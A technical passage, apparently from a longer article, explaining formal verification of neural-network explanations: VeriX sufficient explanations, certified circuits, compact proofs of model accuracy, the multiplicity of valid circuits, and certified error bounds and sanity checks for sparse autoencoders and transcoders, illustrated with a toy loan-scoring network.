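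De Palma and colleagues therefore proposed a different kind of explanation, which separates pixels with a counterexample from unresolved ones. The unresolved pixels stay free during later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In a test on only three images, this reduced the average time for a digit to 74 minutes. The explanations contained an average of 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 were unresolved.

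Under this definition, a counterexample is weaker evidence that the explanation needs a pixel, because the unresolved pixels can change too. De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. In the ordinary procedure, the verifier proved that the eighth feature could stay free. In the new procedure, the verifier found a counterexample for the eighth feature when the unresolved seventh feature was also free. So the eighth feature can help change the prediction, but a smaller sufficient explanation exists without it.

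*FAME* (2026) reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+, and the first formal explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Its "abstract explanations" need not be minimal, but the method can measure how far from minimal they might be in the worst case.

### Why verification is expensive

A verifier has to account for every pattern of on and off units that the permitted inputs can produce. Within each pattern the network is linear, so standard methods can find the lowest score. In the toy network, when income is between 0.8 and 1.0 and debt is between 0.1 and 0.3, the first unit is always on, but the second can be either on or off. The lowest score is 1.2 if the second unit is off and 1.1 if it is on. A verifier that considers both cases finds the true minimum of 1.1, whereas interval arithmetic alone could prove only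 that the score is at least 1.0.

Each ReLU unit that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 100 of them could produce about 10³⁰. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Wu and colleagues rely on this result. You can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but no known algorithm can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case. Verifiers avoid checking many cases individually by bounding groups of them together, so some large networks are easier to verify than the worst case suggests.

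Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is even harder than finding a minimal one. A minimal explanation takes one verifier call per feature, but proving that it is also the smallest means ruling out every set with fewer features, and each set is a separate verification problem. VeriX doesn't attempt this. Wu and colleagues think the available methods require too much computation for large models, and they choose the order in which to test features by a rule of thumb meant to keep explanations small.

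The largest network that Ladner and colleagues list from the 2026 verification competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Its benchmark has 18 problems and a total time limit of six hours, an average of 20 minutes per problem. Explaining one image by testing every input separately would take 5.7 years if each verifier call used the full 20 minutes. Many calls would finish sooner, and testing inputs in batches would reduce the number of calls, but this is still far from practical.

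The competition's benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic design with most language models, uses networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The DeepSeek model in CTGT's experiment is more than 900,000 times as large. Some tools handle larger networks by giving weaker guarantees than a proof. The Vanderbilt University team behind NNV included a statistical method that it says scales better but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

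Building a verifier has become easier. The runner-up in 2026 was vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. Better software can raise the practical limits, but it does not make the underlying problem any easier. A verifier's result also depends on whether its code is correct and how rounding affects its calculations.

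### Explanations that are too large or too local

Even a proof that is practical to compute may not help the reader. An MNIST explanation with 457 pixels covers more than half the image, and De Palma and colleagues describe such an explanation as too coarse to provide meaningful insights. This is partly because classifiers also depend on what is absent. When Wu and colleagues explained why a network recognised a "2", the explanation included black background pixels, since white ones there could have made the digit look like a "0" or a "3". Counterexamples make such an explanation easier to read, because they show which other digit each pixel helps to exclude.

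The lender could shorten its explanations by choosing a smaller ε, but they would then guarantee less. Wu and colleagues show this with an image of a "0". If pixels can change by only 1 per cent, the prediction never changes and the explanation is empty. As the limit rises towards 100 per cent, more pixels have to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues recommend showing the user a colour map of the results at several limits, and leave the choice of limit to the user. As with the baseline in SHAP, a different value can produce a different explanation that is just as correct.

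For the traffic signs, the limit of 0.5 per cent is just over one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. VeriX's explanation for one "keep right" sign consists mainly of the arrow. The proof covers only almost invisible changes to the rest of the photograph, so it doesn't guarantee that the network would recognise the same arrow if the sign stood in front of a different building or the sky were noticeably darker.

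Removing the limit would solve this problem, but the guarantee would then have to hold for images in which every free pixel is random noise. No camera would produce such images, yet the explanation would have to include enough pixels for the guarantee to cover them.

Someone also has to interpret the pixels in an explanation. Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway, using images from a camera on the wing. Besides the painted lines, the explanations included an area at the bottom of the image that often showed only bare tarmac. Wu and colleagues think the network uses this area to detect the absence of a centre line. This interpretation is plausible, but the verifier proved only that the estimate stays within the permitted error if the selected pixels don't change and the others change by at most 5 per cent.

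## Proofs about the mechanism inside a network

A sufficient explanation identifies the inputs that determine a decision, but doesn't show how the network gets from them to its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out from the network's weights and activations, and most of their evidence comes from experiments on sample inputs. Two groups have replaced some of these experiments with proofs. Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan prove that a small part of a network behaves like the whole. A team led by Jason Gross uses an account of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

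### When a circuit matches its network

Researchers test whether a circuit is responsible for a behaviour by patching, which means running the network after replacing the activations outside the circuit. The simplest kind of patching replaces them with zeros, and other kinds use average activations or activations from a different input. If the output hardly changes, the circuit passes the test, but only for the inputs they tried.

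Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees that cover a continuous set of inputs Z. Input robustness is the match within a fixed tolerance, δ, that the first section described, with everything outside the circuit held at chosen constants:

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

For the toy network, let Z be the box used earlier, with incomes from 0.8 to 1.0 and debts from 0.1 to 0.3. If the lender keeps the first unit and sets the second to 0, the circuit computes the rule 2(x1 − x2), which stays within 0.3 of the full score on Z, so the circuit is input-robust with a tolerance of 0.3. Keeping only the second unit would lower the score by at least 1.0.

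Setting a unit to zero is somewhat arbitrary, because the unit may never output zero in normal use. The other guarantee, patching robustness, instead lets the parts outside the circuit take any activations that the network could give them for some input in Z, while the circuit receives a fixed reference input. For the applicant at (0.9, 0.2), the first unit contributes 1.4 and the second can contribute anything from 0 to 0.3, so the patched score lies between 1.4 and 1.7, within 0.2 of the true score of 1.5.

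Both guarantees become meaningless if the tolerance is too large. Suppose the lender allows an error of 0.4 and disables both units, fixing each at its value for (0.9, 0.2). The score is then always 1.5, which is within 0.4 of every true score in the box, since those run from 1.1 to 1.9. An empty circuit therefore passes the test. Hadad and colleagues had a similar case, in which one search on a digit classifier removed every neuron, and they excluded it from their results.

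### Proving the match

A verifier normally checks one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the network and the circuit into a single network, which they call a siamese encoding. They copy the network, disable everything outside the circuit in the copy, and give both versions the same input. The verifier then checks that the two outputs differ by at most δ. For patching robustness, the copy instead receives the reference input, the original receives any input in Z, and extra connections carry activations from the original to the disabled positions in the copy.

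Interval arithmetic works poorly for such a pair because it does not account for terms that the two scores share. In the toy network, it puts the full score between 1.0 and 2.1 and the circuit's score between 1.0 and 1.8, which proves only that they differ by at most 1.1. Both scores contain the term 2·ReLU(x1 − x2), and a verifier that keeps its bounds as formulas in x1 and x2 can cancel it and prove the limit of 0.3. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier whose bounds are linear formulas.

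Hadad and colleagues' search for a circuit works like VeriX, except that it removes parts of the network, one at a time, instead of freeing input features. With zero patching and a tolerance of 0.3, the search removes the toy network's second unit and keeps the first. As with VeriX, the result depends on the order, and they always work backwards from the last layer.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

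People generally find smaller circuits easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1. It has six parts:

- A outputs x2.
- B and C both output x1.
- D and E both output 1 if x1 and x2 differ, and 0 otherwise.
- F always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. B and C cancel each other, as do D and E, so the network's output always equals x2. A circuit matches the network if it gives the same output for all four possible inputs.

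| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is indispensable | All six parts, since removing A breaks the match, although F could go |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the match | A, B and C, although B and C could go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the match | B and D |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer parts | A |

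Stronger kinds of minimal circuit take more verifier calls to find. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of parts for a quasi-minimal circuit, and with the square of the number of parts for a locally minimal one. A single pass of the search takes one call per part, and Hadad and colleagues prove that it produces a subset-minimal circuit if the match is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a matching circuit never breaks the match. The six-part network is not monotonic, because A matches but A and B together do not.

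They also prove that the match is monotonic under three conditions. The circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching set must include the input set, and any activations that different parts can reach separately must also be able to occur together. The last condition is very hard to meet. In the toy network's box, the first unit can output 0.5 and the second can output 0, but no applicant produces both outputs. In a deeper network, each layer's activations determine the next layer's, so they can't combine freely.

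To find the smallest possible circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks every circuit. If the match is monotonic, the smallest selection that includes at least one part from every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. They tried this on 50 images of digits, with blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier calls per image. A partial list of blocking sets gives only a lower limit on the circuit's size. Some circuits from the ordinary search were exactly that size, so if monotonicity holds, no smaller circuit could match.

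### Results on image models

Hadad and colleagues tested input robustness on four image models, one of which was for TaxiNet, the aircraft taxiing task that Wu and colleagues used for VeriX. For each circuit, they took three images, all from one class if the model was a classifier, and allowed every pixel to vary slightly. They compared their method with the same search using only the three unaltered images, then used the verifier to check how many of the resulting circuits were input-robust. The circuits were made up of neurons in the MNIST model and of filters, which detect small visual patterns, in the other three.

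| Task | Parts in the model | Average circuit, three images only | Share of these circuits certified | Average circuit, with verifier | Time per circuit, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every circuit found with the verifier was certified, because the search removes a part only after a successful proof. The faster search took less than a second. The certified shares exclude the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

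The low shares may make ordinary circuit discovery look worse than it is. A search that only checks three images keeps removing parts until the error on those images is close to the tolerance, so a tiny change to a pixel can push the error past the limit. A circuit that exceeds the tolerance even slightly fails the test. When Hadad and colleagues changed the test on MNIST to require only that the correct digit keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of the circuits from the ordinary search passed.

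The size of the certified circuit also depends on how a match is defined. Under that test, the average certified MNIST circuit had 12 of the model's 34 neurons. The average was 16 under the main test, which limits only the error in the correct digit's score (to 2.0), so the circuit could still choose a different digit from the full model. Limiting the error in all ten scores raised the average to 28 neurons, even with a looser tolerance of 4.0.

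These proofs cover very small sets of inputs. For traffic signs, each pixel could change by 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as usual, that is about a quarter of one step in an ordinary digital photograph with 256 brightness levels, so the set contains no other photograph stored at that precision. On MNIST, increasing the permitted change from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average circuit size from 16 neurons to 29. Each circuit also accounts for only one batch of three images, not for how the model recognises a "3" in general.

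On MNIST, circuits certified for patching robustness averaged 17 neurons, compared with 20 for zero patching and 19 for patching with average activations. Certification can therefore produce a smaller circuit, probably because the disabled neurons keep realistic values. Only 58 per cent of the zero-patching circuits and 56 per cent of the average-activation circuits passed the verifier's test. On CIFAR-10, with a much stricter tolerance, the certified circuits kept 66 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each. The verifier ran out of time in 31 per cent of the comparisons for that model.

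The verifier does not determine what any of these parts do. For one photograph of a bird, the certified circuit included a filter that the other circuit lacked. Hadad and colleagues compared activation maps and saw that this filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of an adversarial change to the image occurred. Based on this one image, they suggest that the filter may stabilise the circuit there.

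### From an explanation to a proved accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove statements about a model's accuracy over every possible input. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has a single attention head, which gives each position in the sequence a weight and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions.

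There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that this takes about a minute. But each additional number in the sequence multiplies the work by 64, and with 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ sequences. A proof for longer sequences has to use some knowledge of how the model works.

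Gross and colleagues found a simple mechanism in the weights. The model attends more to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so almost all the attention in the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25 goes to 40. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The same description fitted all 151 models they trained from different random starting points, which were right on 99.92 per cent of sequences on average.

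To turn this description into a proof, they wrote a program that calculates a number from a model's weights, and proved that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The description guided the program's design, but the proof doesn't assume that the description is true. If the description is wrong for a particular model, the program returns a low number, perhaps zero.

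One program checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For 12, 40, 7, 25, it checks simpler sequences that contain 40, end in 25 and include either 12 or 7, but not both. Because attention takes a weighted average, a model that gets all the simpler sequences right must also get the original right. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) ways to choose the three numbers. Any sequence the program can't verify this way counts as an error.

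Shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by putting all the numbers well below the largest into one group and assuming the worst case for that group. This weakens the guarantee only slightly if the model ignores small numbers. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of this idea, bringing the total to 102 proof strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy |
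|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Group the small numbers and approximate the path that bypasses attention, with only a crude limit on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Checking combinations of three numbers takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every sequence, and lowers the certified accuracy by less than five percentage points. Grouping the small numbers shortens the proof by another factor of 16 but lowers the certified accuracy by a quarter. The model's actual accuracy is the same in every row, so the differences come only from how much accuracy each proof can guarantee.

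On the toy network, interval arithmetic added up worst cases that no single input could produce together. The correction in the fourth row addresses this problem by rearranging the sum so that its parts share fewer variables, which doubles the certified accuracy in this case.

Researchers can also use certified accuracy to grade an explanation. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. For proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found higher certified accuracy in models where this assumption was closer to the truth. In the clearest case, how closely the assumption held accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in certified accuracy between models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations this way because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Gross told Filan that the project began as a way to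 get proofs about networks and became a way to measure explanations because such proofs are so hard to get.

### Small errors that accumulate

The main obstacle to such proofs is accounting for the parts of a network that seem to do nothing. In these transformers, a small component of attention depends on a number's position in the sequence. When Gross and colleagues set it to zero, the average accuracy changed from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. A proof must still rule out every case in which the component might matter, even though an experimenter would reasonably conclude from this result that it doesn't.

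When many components each add a small error, the total error a proof must allow for is much larger than the total on a typical input. If 100 components each add an independent error of 0.1, upwards or downwards at random, the total is typically about 1, because most of the errors cancel. Unless a proof shows that the errors must cancel, it has to allow for a total of 10.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with attention, which depends on a product of four matrices. Approximating the product directly introduces only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately would take less computation, but assuming the four errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the certified accuracy becomes trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. One option they suggest is to estimate typical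 behaviour instead of proving the worst case, which might scale better but would no longer give a certified bound.

### Attempts on other models

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to 100 networks with one hidden layer, trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Researchers had proposed two explanations of how such networks work, called cosets and ρ-sets. Proofs based on cosets never certified an accuracy above zero. Proofs based on ρ-sets certified nearly 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Inspection showed that many of the networks with a zero didn't fit the ρ-sets explanation, so for those networks the failed proofs were a correct sign that it didn't apply. A zero alone is weaker evidence of a wrong explanation, because accumulated small errors can also cause one.

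People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate the work with a crosscoder, a secondary model trained to reconstruct a network's activations at many layers from a single set of features. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The proof would start from the loss that the reconstruction implies and add an upper bound on the difference between the reconstruction and the real model. This would account for the crosscoder's errors, so the proof wouldn't have to assume that the crosscoder is accurate.

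The method works in principle, but for the whole language model it gives vacuous bounds, which prove nothing useful. This is partly because each layer can magnify the errors of the layer before. If ten layers each doubled an error, 0.01 would grow to about 10. Interactions between features add further errors. The method does give useful bounds for single MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps.

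Reducing the interactions might help. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies an average of 30 per cent of the total feature strength at a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 80 per cent and increased the reconstruction error by only 20 per cent, but the bounds for the full model remained vacuous.

### When several circuits pass the same test

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both kinds of proof still work only on small models and certify behaviour without identifying a unique correct circuit. To investigate how many circuits can pass the same test, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

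They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly on the test data. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, all consistent with the activations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

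The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

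They tested their circuits on sampled inputs, and a certificate over a continuous set would probably exclude some of them. But a proof of faithfulness can still leave several circuits, as in Hadad and colleagues' six-part network. Part A alone gives the right output for every possible input, and so do four pairs: B with D, B with E, C with D, and C with E. All five circuits are exactly faithful and subset-minimal, yet they describe different methods. A copies the second input, whereas B and D work out the answer from the first input and whether the two inputs differ. Requiring robustness to patching doesn't rule any of them out either, because for each circuit the outputs of the disabled parts always cancel if they all come from the same input.

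Choosing the smallest circuit can be misleading. Here it leaves only A, but changing B's output in the full network changes the answer just as changing A's does, so someone who accepted A as the explanation would wrongly expect B to be irrelevant. There can also be more than one smallest circuit, and a network made of three copies of A would have three. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. Compact proofs can also be used to rank rival explanations, as they were for the group-operation networks, but two explanations might lead to equally short and tight proofs.

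Méloux and colleagues are more hopeful about stricter causal criteria, which require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify anything it omits. For the six-part network, one such test would let each disabled part take any of its possible values independently of the others. No circuit that omits A, B, C, D or E can pass, because changing that part alone changes the answer. Only F can be omitted, because it always outputs 0. This test gives a unique minimal circuit, but that circuit contains five of the six parts, so it is hardly simpler than the network.

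Some philosophers of science would accept several explanations as long as each is useful for prediction or control. The circuit with only the first unit is good enough for predicting the toy network's score to within 0.3 for applicants in the box, even if other circuits also work. But it would mislead a lender who wanted to stop the network approving people with high debts, because outside the box the second unit can lead to an approval by itself, as it does at (0.9, 0.9).

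## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders as replacement networks

A proof that a neuron belongs to a circuit is more useful if people can tell what the neuron does. In language models this is often difficult, because one neuron may respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described such neurons as polysemantic and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. Many researchers have since trained replacement networks, which imitate part of a model using units that are easier to label.

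A replacement network is a secondary model, so interpreting it explains the original model only to the extent that it imitates the original faithfully. Gorlla's word "monosemanticity" echoes the title of Anthropic's 2023 study, and his criticism of trained proxies fits replacement networks much better than SHAP.

### How a replacement network works

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

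x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is the list of activations, each f is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's strength. There are many more features than neurons, but most of the strengths are zero for any given input.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "loan" as (1, 0), "river" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "music" as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron reacts to all three, so no single label fits it. But if only one feature is present at a time, the two activations together identify that feature.

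A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It turns the activations into a longer list of feature strengths, z, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

z = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

SAE(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here φ is ReLU or a similar function, and training sets the weights W and the constants b. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

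The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero.

For the two-neuron layer, an autoencoder that used the three directions as both its encoder and decoder weights would reproduce some activations exactly and others poorly. Given the activations for "river", (−0.5, 0.87), the encoder calculates −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0, and the decoder returns the original activations. If "loan" and "river" are both present at full strength, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The encoder then gives each of the two features a strength of only 0.5, so the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half of the original activations.

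A transcoder uses the same formula but imitates a calculation instead of copying its input. It receives the input h of an MLP layer and tries to reproduce that layer's output:

TC(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

A very small transcoder for the toy network might have one feature, the gap between income and debt, and output 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.15. For the applicant at (0.9, 0.2), it gives 1.55 instead of the true 1.5. At (0.9, 0.9), its only feature is off, so it cannot explain why the network approves that applicant, and neither can the lender's rule, 2(x1 − x2).

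Researchers can add a correction that removes a replacement network's error on one input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that such corrections partly defeat the purpose of reproducing the model's mechanism. They study how far a replacement network can differ from the model over a whole set of inputs, and they give certified bounds for layers of real language models.

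### What happens when a sentence changes slightly

Ladner and Althoff first tested how stable the features are. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles and chose a target word in each, preferring words with many dictionary meanings. They reworded the text before the target. The smallest change replaced one word with a synonym, and the largest was a full paraphrase by a language model.

For each sentence, they recorded the activations that the rewordings produced at the target word and computed the smallest box containing them all. They then searched this box for the point that most changed the replacement network's 20 strongest features. They measured the overlap between the old and new top-20 lists as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The table gives the overlap in each replacement network's worst layer.

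| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.21 |
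| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means the two lists share eight or nine of their 20 features, and 0.05 means they share about two. GPT-2's autoencoder gave the lowest figures, though its averages over all layers were higher, at 0.37 and 0.13. Even the best result after a full paraphrase, 0.38 for GPT-2's transcoder, means that only 11 of the 20 features stayed on the list.

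These are the worst cases a search found, and they need not correspond to any real sentence. In the toy network, the applicants at (0.8, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.3) both have a gap of 0.7 between income and debt. The smallest box around them also contains (0.8, 0.3), where the gap is 0.5. A box in GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and so contains far more of these combinations. Actual rewordings may therefore change the features much less. But the search may also have missed worse points in the box.

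A useful guarantee must show that the list of features is stable and also limit the difference between the replacement network and the model. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement network with the same features always switched on would have a perfect overlap of 1, whatever the model computed.

### Proving how closely the two match

Ladner and Althoff call a replacement network δ-equivalent to the model if no coordinate of its output is wrong by more than δ, for any activations h in the set. For an autoencoder and a transcoder respectively, this means

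‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

where ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest error in any coordinate. To check this, they build a difference network, which gives both parts the same input and subtracts one output from the other. A verifier then tries to prove that every coordinate of the result lies between −δ and δ. Hadad and colleagues' siamese encoding works on the same principle, but it compares a network with a part of itself, while the difference network compares it with a separately trained imitation.

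The smallest valid δ, written δ*, is usually too hard to calculate, so Ladner and Althoff bound it from above and below. Any error that a search finds is a lower bound on δ*, and any δ for which the verifier succeeds is a certified upper bound.

In the toy transcoder example, the usual box has income from 0.8 to 1.0 and debt from 0.1 to 0.3. A search that tried only the applicant at (0.9, 0.2) would find an error of 0.05. Interval arithmetic proves only that the two scores differ by at most 0.95, so δ*, the largest error on the box, lies between 0.05 and 0.95. A better search would try (1.0, 0.3), where the error is 0.15. A verifier that cancels the term the two scores share would prove that the error never exceeds 0.15, so δ* is exactly 0.15.

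The main obstacle for real replacement networks is the number of features. GPT-2's autoencoder has 24,576 in each layer. Ladner and Althoff's verifier first calculates the range of each feature's input, then encloses φ between two parallel lines over that range. For example, if a ReLU receives an input s between −0.1 and 0.3, its output always lies between 0.75s and 0.75s + 0.075. Once every feature has such a pair of lines, the encoder, the lines and the decoder combine into one 768-by-768 matrix plus an allowance for error. This reduces the work by a factor of about 32 for GPT-2, and a typical check took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. But the allowances for thousands of features add up, so the certified bound can be well above the true error.

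Ladner and Althoff proved that the autoencoder's error in an early layer of GPT-2 was below 1 for a typical sentence. This is a modest guarantee, because perturbing the input changed the model's own activations by about the same amount. In later layers, both the upper and lower bounds on the error rose. The lower bound comes from errors that the search actually found, so its rise cannot be due to a weakness of the verifier. Transcoders generally had larger errors than autoencoders, probably because imitating a calculation is harder than copying an input.

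The method also works on an autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1.2 billion parameters. In layer 1, the median lower and upper bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 when the box came from single synonyms, and 0.187 and 1.935 when it came from full paraphrases. The gap is wider for paraphrases partly because this autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features. In a larger box, almost any feature could be among those 32, so the verifier has to account for far more possibilities.

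### Training for a better guarantee

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to make it easier to certify. At each training step, they calculated a region containing every error that could occur in a box around the input, and penalised the region's size as well as the ordinary error. The certified upper bound for a typical sentence fell by about 90 per cent. The average number of active features also fell, from 74 to 14, which leaves fewer for a person to read.

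The remaining error was large, with a median upper bound of about 50, while a typical sentence's box extended only about 0.7 from its centre. For a quarter of the test sentences, the bound was above 870. Retraining also made the autoencoder less accurate on the original sentences. When Ladner and Althoff shrank every box to 0.01 on either side of the original activations, the retrained autoencoder's median bound was 30, compared with 11 for the original.

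Retraining did not make the features very stable. To prove that a feature stays among the top 20, the verifier counts how many others could overtake it. For example, suppose feature A's strength ranges from 5 to 7, B's from 3 to 6 and C's from 2 to 4. A is always in the top two, because only B can reach A's minimum of 5. B has no such guarantee, because A and C can both exceed its minimum of 3. By this test, the retrained autoencoder provably kept only two or three of its 20 strongest features.

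Ladner and Althoff think this is largely because GPT-2 itself is fragile. Replacing one word with a synonym changes GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21 per cent of the time, and a faithful replacement should reflect such changes. This explanation is reasonable, but the effect of fragility is hard to separate from the effect of the boxes, which include activations that no rewording produces. An unchanged next word doesn't show which is responsible either, because a model can make the same prediction from different activations.

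The proofs also cover each layer separately. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from a sample of rewordings, so a rewording outside the sample may produce activations that no proof covers. To certify the whole model, they would have to show that every output a layer can produce from inputs in its box falls inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging them would loosen the bounds, much as errors growing from layer to layer made the crosscoder's bounds vacuous for a whole model. A replacement network can also be accurate and still lack a feature that somebody needs to see.

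### Tests against random features

A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the model's own features. In the two-neuron example, any two non-parallel directions can describe every possible pair of activations, whether or not those directions correspond to "loan" or "river". Sparsity is supposed to rule out such arbitrary descriptions.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders can recover known directions from artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each activation from about 20 of them, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 features. When every direction was equally common, three of the four kinds reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found only three of the 3,200. The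 fourth kind, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, found 99.9 per cent of the directions.

In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four autoencoders reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK found 43 per cent of the directions and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. This matters to an auditor looking for rare behaviour, although real features depend on one another in ways the artificial ones did not.

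Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had random components, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version had a fixed random encoder, so chance determined which inputs activated each feature. Another had a fixed random decoder, which made each feature's direction random. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

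The soft-frozen version did almost as well as the ordinarily trained one, reproducing 79 per cent of the variation in the activations compared with 85 per cent. In another test, a language model wrote labels for the features, and a second model used the labels to predict which texts activate each feature. Its predictions were 88 per cent accurate for the soft-frozen version and 90 per cent for the ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues also tried to edit single facts, such as changing the country a model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city. The soft-frozen version matched or exceeded the ordinary one on this test.

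This comparison makes ordinary autoencoders look worse than it should, because the soft-frozen directions can still learn a lot and so are not very random. In a space this large, a random direction has a cosine similarity close to 0 with any given concept. If training can turn that direction until its similarity with its starting point falls to 0.8, its similarity with the concept can rise to 0.6.

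The fully random versions, a stricter test, reproduced only 58 to 60 per cent of the variation. They scored around 0.6 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary training, so training improves the features on these measures. But in a test that used a single feature to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, the random and trained decoders both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

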